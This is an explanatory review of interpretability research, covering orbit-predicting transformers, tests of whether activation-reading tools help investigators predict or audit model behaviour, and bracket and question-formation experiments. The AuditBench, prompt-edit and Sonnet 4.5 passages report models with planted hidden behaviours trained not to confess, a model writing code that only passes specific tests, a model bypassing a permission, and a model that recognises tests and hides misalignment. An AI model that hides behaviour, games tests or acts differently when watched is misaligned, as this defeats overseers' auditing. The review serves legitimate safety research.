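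The model had learned the map of positions only roughly. The best linear read-out of position from the trained vectors had an R² of about 0.86, and it turned a circular orbit into four blurred clumps. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map cannot compute distances, and so cannot compute gravity. They concede that the map might be stored non-linearly. The model's near-perfect predictions suggest that it had precise positions in some form, so the blurred map may only partly explain why it did not learn the law of gravity.

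In smaller experiments on one-dimensional waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens *D* and the number of bins *V*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the map's error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Fine bins therefore need a lot of data, which helps explain why the original map was still blurred after 20 billion tokens.

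Feeding the network coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the problem, since 0.500 and 0.501 are close from the start. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attributed this to accumulating errors. When a model predicts a long stretch of orbit, it uses its own slightly wrong predictions as input, and the simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to cope with imperfect ones. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers beat bins at every amount of training data tested. Without noise, bins could still do better when there was plenty of data.

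This model predicted orbits well, but it still did not seem to work by computing forces. Liu and colleagues then varied how many past positions it could see. Newton's laws need only two. The next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet moves from 9.8 to 10.0 along one axis and no force acts, it continues to 10.2. If gravity contributes −0.05, it reaches 10.15. Kepler's approach is to fit an ellipse to many past positions and continue along the curve.

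To tell the two apart, the researchers trained linear probes for the quantities each method would need. For Newton, these were the force's strength and its two components. For Kepler, they were the ellipse's long and short axes and a vector giving its orientation and how stretched it is.

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

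Between these extremes, longer contexts steadily made the ellipse easier to decode from the network's activations and the force harder. This supports the claim that context length affects what the network represents, and it is better evidence than a single successful probe because the researchers changed one factor and the two read-outs moved in opposite directions. Showing that the network also uses the force would take an intervention, such as changing the force in the activations and checking that the predicted orbit changes accordingly. The "wrong" quantities could still be decoded with an R² of 0.9, so the two solutions are less distinct than the names Kepler and Newton suggest.

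### What the second study changes

Vafa and colleagues had shown that a transformer can predict orbits without having learned Newton's law. The second study supports that point, since the long-context model predicted distant positions more accurately than the short-context model that represented forces. But it undermines the broader conclusion that transformers trained to predict sequences end up with a patchwork of heuristics, because a long-context transformer with better inputs represented something coherent, the ellipse.

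Nobody has shown that the new recipe would have passed the original test. Liu and colleagues probed their models instead of fine-tuning them to predict forces, and they gave every star the same mass, whereas star masses in the original data varied tenfold. A network can estimate a planet's speed and direction from two past positions, but it would need at least a third to estimate how strongly the star pulls. Two positions are enough in the simplified data because the only unknown mass, the star's, is fixed.

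How a network is built and trained matters most when the data fit more than one law. According to *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026), even an endless, noiseless recording of a motion does not identify the law that produced it. For example, a planet on a circular orbit is always at the same distance from its star, so an inverse-square law and an inverse-cube law would predict the same motion if both gave the right force at that distance. A network trained only on that orbit could learn either law, and its architecture and training procedure would determine which.

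Other training recipes also produce representations that match known laws. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained a model on simulated positions and velocities. In one run, frequencies in the model's internal representation fell with orbit size with an exponent of −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 given by Kepler's period law. But Kepler found that law without knowing about gravity, so the match is not evidence that the model represents forces.

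Such differences can be attributed to one part of a recipe only if the rest stays the same. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) trained its planetary models on the same 100,000 trajectories for the same number of updates. The test sets in each pair differed in one physical parameter, with all other random choices kept the same. By contrast, the two orbit studies differ in data, time steps and tests as well as the recipe.

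### One recipe, many networks

Retraining produces a different network. If a classifier retrained with photos of cows on sand no longer relies on grass, that shows how the photos affect this kind of training, but it doesn't explain the original network's weights. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar confusion in research that tries to find the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Because examples seen late in training have more influence, an example's average contribution over many reshuffled runs can differ from its contribution to the one run that produced the model in use.

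Repeating the same training can give different results. Three transformers that Yang and colleagues trained on the same 100 million words of Wikipedia averaged 65.7% on "wanna", with a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. Near the point where an ability first appears, models that differ only in their seed can fall into distinct groups that generalise differently and use different internal mechanisms. An average over these groups describes none of them, so it helps to train many models, as one team did with hundreds of small bracket classifiers. Other results are more stable across seeds. Marosi and Antal studied two 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, whose training had left out the capitals of countries. To learn the capitals from their final checkpoints, the models needed 1.8% and 1.1% of the text required when starting from scratch.

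Fine-tuning comes closer to studying a particular network because it starts from that network's weights, but then it changes them. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) states this concern in its subtitle, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics". Results from Vafa and colleagues give it some support. When they fine-tuned the Othello transformer on 10 examples, it scored 0.86 for respecting states and 0.36 for distinguishing them. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. The scores therefore reflect both the network and the amount of fine-tuning.

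Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as something that turns a small dataset into predictions, so they set out to measure how well a model adapts to new problems. Their test shows that the orbit model will probably do badly when adapted to new physics problems. We learn less from it about how the model predicted orbits before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning might have overwritten a representation of force or failed to use it.

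Researchers who change the training still need to run experiments inside the network. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compared ordinary training text with a mix that included synthetic passages designed to exercise a copying mechanism, using the same amount of computation. The paper warns that researchers should test whether the model's behaviour has come to depend on the mechanism, not just whether such data strengthens its internal signs. Developers can also plant a behaviour through training so that they know in advance what a tool should find, but they still have to check that the training worked as intended.

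Retraining the largest commercial models for each hypothesis would cost far too much, so claims about them have to rely on smaller ones. Marosi and Antal used models with up to 1 billion parameters to predict how far withholding data would delay six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, and the predictions were close. But they had to measure most skills separately. A formula that predicted the effect for checks in chess without any fitting was badly wrong for matching brackets. Small models are therefore a much more reliable guide when researchers have tested the same skill across several sizes than when they have to extrapolate from one skill to another.

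## Do post-hoc tools help to predict the results of experiments?

Experiments take time and computing power, so predicting some of their results would be useful. A post-hoc explanation that accurately describes a network should help with this.

Researchers can test this with forward simulation, which compares the predictions of an investigator who sees a tool's output with those of one who sees only ordinary evidence, such as a sample of the network's answers. They call any improvement the tool's uplift. In recent studies the investigators are language models, which makes it easy to repeat the comparison thousands of times. Uplift depends on the investigator as well as the tool, because information that the investigator cannot interpret doesn't improve its predictions.

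### Could the investigator just have asked?

Suppose a language model recommends a car only if it costs less than $20,000, and gives this reason when asked. An investigator might work out the rule from ten recommendations and a tool's output, but not from the recommendations alone. The tool would then seem to have uncovered something hidden, even though the investigator could have learned the rule by asking the model a single question.

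Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They prove a limit on how much a tool can help someone who already has some examples of the model's answers and the model's own explanation:

0 ≤ accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it ≤ √(*I* / 2)

*I* measures, in units called nats, how much the tool's output reveals about the model's answer to a new input beyond what the investigator could already work out. If the model's explanation gives the complete rule, *I* is 0 and no tool can help. If *I* is 0.02, a tool can add at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The formula describes ideal investigators, whose predictions don't get worse when they see useless information, but real investigators can do worse with a tool than without it.

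To control what models would reveal when asked, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known rule or hidden behaviour. Each was a version of Gemma-2-2B that answered yes or no to descriptions with ten fields. In one scenario, the fields described a request to an AI system, and a rule might give "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The rules were randomly generated decision trees that tested one to four fields. A third of the models learned to explain their answers truthfully, a third learned to cite fields the rule didn't use, and a third weren't trained to explain themselves.

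The investigator, GPT-5.1, received ten inputs with the model's answers, usually along with one other kind of information about those inputs. It wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 applied to 90 new inputs. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the model's answers. RelP is a refined form of gradient attribution. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would produce if they went straight to the output.

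| Extra information | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false. They also beat the unaided investigator when explanations were truthful, but in that case asking the model worked better than any tool. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement in any condition.

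The gains from gradients need careful interpretation, because a tool can beat the unaided investigator without supplying any information that the examples lack. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that has no access to the model's internals. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about the same as plain gradients. The program has an advantage because it is built to consider only decision trees, which is the correct form of the rule, but its success means that GPT-5.1 had left some of the information in the examples unused.

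RelP did help investigators identify which fields mattered. With models that had not been trained to explain themselves, investigators using RelP scored 78% on a measure that rewards naming the right fields and penalises naming wrong ones, compared with 68% for the tree-searching program and 62% for the unaided investigator. Much of this advantage disappeared in the final predictions because the investigators still had to guess the thresholds, such as whether the risk had to exceed 70 or 50.

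A further analysis suggests why the other tools failed. For 80 of the car-buying models, the researchers examined why each tool's scores varied between fields. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation with RelP, but only about 2% with the logit lens. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens mostly showed that the text mentioned a colour or a brand, which the investigator could already see. Of these readings, a gradient is the closest to an experiment because it measures how the answer changes when the input changes slightly.

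### Evidence that investigators do not use

Auditors often don't know what behaviour they are looking for, so their task is more open-ended than predicting yes-or-no answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They installed each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of different strength.

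The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished documents for the model to continue, and did not read the model's internals.

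Tools that used the models' internals raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% on the models trained with documents and the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost 4 points on average. The comparison with the prompting tools is not fully equal, because the SAE tool showed features from 50 fixed, generic prompts, while the prompting tools could be used to follow up a lead with new prompts.

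Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce relevant evidence without improving the investigator's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. One model hid that it was writing code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but investigators kept asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. They also underused simple prompting tools, never asking the model to continue raw text in two-thirds of the runs where they could.

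Misleading evidence can also make investigators less successful. One tool was meant to make the model more honest by adding a vector to its activations. Unlike the SAE reading, this is an intervention, but the altered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour. Investigators followed these false leads, which can use up a limited budget, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

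When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a tool should find, but it is unclear whether planted behaviours resemble those that models learn in normal training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted, and used experiments on prompts to determine the correct answers.

CHIVE, an automated procedure, generated these experiments. It began with several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, picked out surprising behaviours and wrote a yes-or-no question that could identify the behaviour in a single response. It then tried about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. After each edit, the model under study gave 30 new responses, and a separate language model answered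 the same question about each. A judge then checked whether the experiments supported the explanation. The whole investigation cost about two dollars.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. It also made the error with other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, but not with multiplier and offset. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

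Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the rest. These labels are fairly reliable, because with 30 responses before and after an edit, chance alone typically moves the difference by no more than about 13 points. The false claims were hard to dismiss, since each described an edit that the investigator had thought worth trying.

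Further checks removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result did not recur when another agent made the same edit in its own words. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma. The researchers repeated the whole test with Qwen3-8B.

Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which claims were true. It saw the conversation and the proposed edit, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the model's activations:

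- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen word.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a chosen word, with their labels.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC for Gemma. AUROC is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

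| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. Results were similar for Qwen. Allowing more requests, or showing activations at more words, changed the score for Opus by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool also produced no gain.

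Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded tools that intervene. A predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment it was supposed to predict, and one that could patch or steer activations could come close to doing so. The result is therefore about reading activations, and is not evidence against activation patching or against experiments in general, which supplied all the correct answers used to check the predictions.

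### What the readings left out

The tools influenced the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the claims where the edit had an effect and 10% of those where it did not. Most of these changes were to predicting no effect. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on those that did, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

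To find out what was missing, the researchers had a language model read the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that did change Gemma's behaviour. Only 3 of these edits (0.6%) had a description explicitly stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour. Searching the descriptions of every word in the conversation, in case Opus had looked at the wrong words, raised the figure only to 1.2%. The researchers analysed only the natural-language autoencoder this way, so these percentages do not apply to the other two tools.

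Weaker hints were common. A judge that did not know which edits had worked found some supporting hint for 47% of the effective edits and 30% of the ineffective ones. Adding this information to the predictions made from the conversation alone changed the AUROC by 0.001, which suggests that the hints mostly repeated what a reader could already see in the conversation.

A reasonable reading of an autoencoder's descriptions can still lead to a wrong prediction. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The change eliminated the behaviour. In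 another case, the descriptions correctly indicated that Gemma's mistake about a piece of code came from a memorised association and not from the surrounding text, and the predictor's probability for the true claim rose from 0.25 to 0.72.

Karvonen and colleagues consider two explanations. Activations from a single run may not contain enough information to predict what would happen under a different prompt, in which case prediction would require access to the weights or circuits. Or the activations may contain the information, but current tools fail to extract it.

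*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) offers some evidence that better tools are possible. It tested ways to detect when Qwen3.6-27B misbehaved, for example by changing a moral judgement to agree with the user. An activation oracle scored an average AUROC of 0.796, again below the 0.828 of a model that read only the transcript. But Qwen itself scored 0.907 after being trained to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role.

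Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper takes as evidence that Qwen was using its own internals. That evidence is weak, because both models also did far worse than the transcript reader, which had no such training. Karvonen and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter models in a similar way and found that each learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own.

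### Why planted and natural behaviours give different results

The three tools in the prompt-edit study had all done well in earlier tests on planted behaviours. One reason for the difference may be that narrow training leaves unusual traces. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, that word may show up in its activations even when the prompt is unrelated to it, so an investigator only has to look for a concept that seems out of place. By contrast, the cause of Gemma's randomNum error was visible in the prompt, and the hard part was recognizing it as the cause.

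If traces of training matter, the same behaviour should be easier or harder to find depending on how researchers install it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They installed each quirk in small models using up to seven training recipes, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Without this control, a tool might do better on one model only because that model's quirk was stronger.

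Success still varied widely between recipes, and the recipe that made one quirk easiest to find often did not do the same for another. The biggest difference came from distillation, in which a second model learns the quirk by imitating the first one's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in their imitators. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training text has an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the model, and that imitators lack this mark because they learn from more ordinary answers.

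Most of the successful readings also compared the model's activations with those of the same model before it acquired the quirk. Someone studying a natural behaviour usually has no such earlier version. Success on AuditBench also depended on training. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the Pando models and found that their general chat quality had fallen to about 86% of the original Gemma's. A language model could distinguish their written reasoning from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on the same hidden rules with a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another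 instead of imitating a given answer. This repaired most of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most, so its poor result in Pando may partly reflect the damage to the models.

The analysis also found a misleading correlation. Among the original Pando models, investigators recovered the rule more often from the more capable ones. This was true even for the investigator without tools, who saw only ten correct applications of the rule and so could not have benefited from the model's ability to chat. The correlation arose because some rules were simpler than they looked. A tree that tests three fields may give the same answer on most of its branches, so that only one field matters. Simple rules were easier to guess, and training on them did less damage to the models' capabilities. The correlation disappeared once the researchers took this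 into account.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with biases that a medical system might plausibly acquire, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients or more aggressive treatment for young ones. All three tools they tried helped investigators find the racial bias, but this was also the easiest bias to find without tools, because the models mentioned race in their written reasoning in 79% of the biased answers. The models mentioned age in only 9% of the answers affected by the age bias, and steering towards honesty made investigators less successful at finding that bias.

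The evidence for a contrast between planted and natural behaviours is limited. SAE features failed in Pando too, even though its rules were planted, and the study of natural behaviours did not test gradient attribution, the only kind of tool that consistently helped in Pando. Attribution might identify which words in a real prompt matter better than the three activation readers did. It might also do worse, because Pando's inputs come in ten separate fields, while the cause in an ordinary conversation may be the order of a list or an ambiguous phrase.

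### Finding what nobody thought to test

People who use these tools can fairly reply that investigators in the prompt-edit study are given a specific hypothesis to judge, whereas Morcos and Leavitt, for instance, value such tools for suggesting hypotheses in the first place. In an example from AuditBench, one model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Investigators discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government to prompt them.

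Prompting tools can be just as good a source of ideas. They exposed the same model in 15 of 16 runs. For the model that praised only Anthropic researchers, none of the tools that used its internals helped, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation did. It invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led investigators to test how it treated people from different companies.

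Karvonen and colleagues doubt that activation readers often suggest ideas that an investigator would not have had without them. They looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but not the responses. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause, and asked for five hypotheses. For every case and both models, the correct hypothesis was among the first three in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

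That is a fair challenge to those four cases, but the test began with behaviours that people had already noticed, and people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for something odd, but their study did not examine this use.

Some questions are hard to test by experiment. Suppose a model passes up a chance to cause serious harm, and researchers want to know whether it did so because it suspected a test. They could try making the situation more realistic, but it is very hard to build a convincing scenario in which an AI system could kill someone. The example comes from a comment under the researchers' forum post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. The commenter, apparently Samuel Marks, who supervised the study, considers such cases the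 strongest argument for reading a model's internals. The prompt-edit study could not include them, because it covered only questions that someone could answer by editing a prompt. Marks still regards the result as evidence against the tools, since he had thought they might help.

The forum post also discusses how Anthropic uses these tools in the reports it publishes with new models. A typical finding is that a model regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it thought doing so was illegitimate, so a finding that sounds like a description of the model's state depends on a causal claim. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive unless an experiment supports them. They also note that most of these case studies don't compare the tool's user with someone who read only the transcript, so it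 is hard to know how much the tool contributed.

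## Is causal evidence needed if a reading of the internals predicts well?

The activation readers in the prompt-edit study did not help anyone predict what Gemma would do, but other readings of a network's internals do predict its behaviour. When they do, it is less clear that researchers also need an experiment showing that the network uses what they have read. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues make a strong case that researchers don't need one, at least when prediction is the goal.

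### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets "true" or "false". Two different rules fit all the training examples. Let *o*(*j*) be the number of opening brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string, and *c*(*j*) the number of closing ones. A string of length *n* is true under

- the counting rule if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)
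- the nesting rule if *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*) and also *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*

The string `(())` is true under both rules and `(()` is false under both. The rules give different answers for `())(`. It has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule makes it true, but its third bracket has no opening bracket to match, so the nesting rule makes it false. The training data contained no strings like this.

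The models had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, their random seeds and their weight decay, a pressure during training to keep weights small. Each labelled at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree. On these, 66 models always answered "true", as the counting rule requires, and 28 answered "false" at least 90% of the time, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 used only the first bracket, answering "true" if it was an opening one. They cannot have used this method on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the familiar strings whose correct label is "false".

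### Predicting the rule from attention

The models answer at a marker at the end of the string, so Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head pays from that marker to each bracket. They call a bracket a violation if, counting up to and including it, closing brackets outnumber opening ones. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation. A head that gives the four brackets weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 distinguishes the violation by attending to it most, while one with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.3 does so by attending to it least.

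The researchers called a head hierarchical if it separated violations from other brackets in one of these ways on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. Most were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other brackets.

A hierarchical head suggests that a model follows the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head answered "false" to most of the test strings, as the nesting rule would. But about a third of the models that behaved this way had no such head, so predicting from the head missed them. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

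The researchers also tested the predictor on models they had not used to fit it. The table gives AUROC scores, where guessing would score 0.5. For the middle column, the held-out models were chosen at random. For the last column, the researchers held out all the models that shared a particular depth and weight decay.

| Evidence | Random unseen models | Unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
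| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A model's depth, number of heads and weight decay predicted its rule better than its internals did when the outcomes of other models with the same settings were known. But the internals still added information, because among models with the same depth and weight decay but different outcomes, those with a hierarchical head tended to follow the nesting rule more closely. When no outcomes were known for a model's settings, those settings predicted its rule little better than chance, but attention still predicted it fairly well.

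The five attention statistics, which include the share of attention on the last tenth of the string and the largest single weight, can be computed without defining a violation. They still predicted which rule a model would follow slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. Attention on familiar strings therefore contains information about which rule a model will follow, but the hierarchical heads' predictive success is weak evidence that violation tracking is the important part of that information.

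Running a model on `())(` is an easier way to find out which rule it follows. The researchers could do this because they knew which inputs would distinguish the rules, but developers of a real system often will not know. Li and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They hope interpretability might eventually provide something like an engineer's tolerances, warning of conditions in which a model is likely to fail before anyone encounters them.

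### Heads that oppose the rule they predict

To test whether the heads help carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions and left everything else in place. A model could in principle still follow the rule after this ablation, since earlier theoretical work had shown that uniform attention is enough for balancing brackets.

After the ablation, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less well, as expected if those heads help apply it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it better, so their attention had been making them follow the rule less well. Yet having a sign-matching head predicted that a model would follow the rule about as well as having a violation-detecting head did. Ablating single heads, or replacing attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

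Something can predict an outcome while working against it. People who take pills for high blood pressure have higher blood pressure than most, although the pills lower it. A doctor could use the pills to predict who has the condition, but would be wrong to conclude that they cause it. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

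For this analysis, however, the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, whereas the predictions had relied on familiar ones. When they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types. One possible reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. Suppressing heads still predict nesting, but the experiment does not show that the sign an observer would see on familiar strings usually belongs to a head that suppresses the rule.

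Ablating attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often changed the answers on unfamiliar strings a great deal. The correlation between the two effects across models was 0.24. A researcher who had tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable elsewhere. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

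They present this as a reason to rely less on causal tests. It could equally be a reason to run them on a wider range of inputs, since only an ablation on the unfamiliar strings showed that the attention mattered there.

### Models that form questions

The second experiment used 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn statements into questions. They differed almost only in their random seeds. As in the study by Yang and colleagues, the two candidate rules are to move the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules turn a training sentence such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" But for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

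Li and colleagues searched the first three layers of 79 models for attention heads that place more than a fifth of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. A head counted if it did this on at least 80% of familiar sentences, and 59 models had one. Of those 59, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that favoured the rule, 85% had such a head.

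These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the main-clause rule, so guessing "main clause" every time would be right for about 67% of models, compared with about 72% for guessing from the heads. The heads carry some information, since only about 8 of the 20 models without one favoured that rule, but they are a much weaker predictor than the one for brackets.

Ablating these heads changed behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average and had no effect on familiar ones. Here the sign neither supported nor suppressed the rule it predicted. Li and colleagues say the reversal they saw with brackets proves only that such a thing can happen, not that it happens in general.

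The label attached to these heads is also doubtful. In the familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary is always the first one, so attention alone can't show whether a head is finding the main clause's auxiliary or simply the first auxiliary. The prediction can work in either case, which is enough for someone who only wants to predict but doesn't establish what the head does.

### What is an explanation for?

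Li and colleagues connect this difference to an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that a successful theory describes things that exist, such as quarks or gravity. Instrumentalists hold that the aim of a theory is to predict observations, whether or not its terms correspond to anything. A realist about neural networks wants to know which algorithm the network runs, while an instrumentalist is content to treat the network *as if* it represented nesting, as long as doing so predicts its behavior. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist position.

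Li and colleagues point out that other sciences rely heavily on correlations. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers without editing anyone's genes. Experiments can also disturb the system they are meant to explain. Editing a gene in a cell may activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so the cells that survive tend to have faulty p53, which can distort cancer research. Li and colleagues ask why isolating one mechanism in a neural network should be any easier.

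The instrumentalist position is weaker when someone wants to change the network. Suppose a developer noticed that models with sign-matching heads tend to nest, and strengthened those heads to make a model nest more reliably. Going by the ablations, this would probably make the model nest less reliably. The correlation is useful for picking out nesting models from a collection, but misleading as a guide to building one.

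Joshi and colleagues illustrate another limit of observation with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only an interaction with a magnet reveals the difference. Two networks could likewise produce the same patterns on every familiar input and still differ. That possibility doesn't refute Li and colleagues, whose models did differ visibly on familiar strings, but other networks are not guaranteed to do so.

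### Judging a tool by its task

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a particular task. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would measure progress on such tasks instead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that tracks a more distant goal.

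They draw on their own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team spent much of 2024 making SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features, but learned little from the better scores about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Nanda explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

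The team's favourite example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it was also very good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. This raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8% and didn't require reverse-engineering the model.

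Interpreting the 8% still depends on the causal question of whether subtracting the vector uncovered the behaviour or induced it. The vector might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour as well as to testing, in which case subtracting it could have induced the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but don't think it happened.

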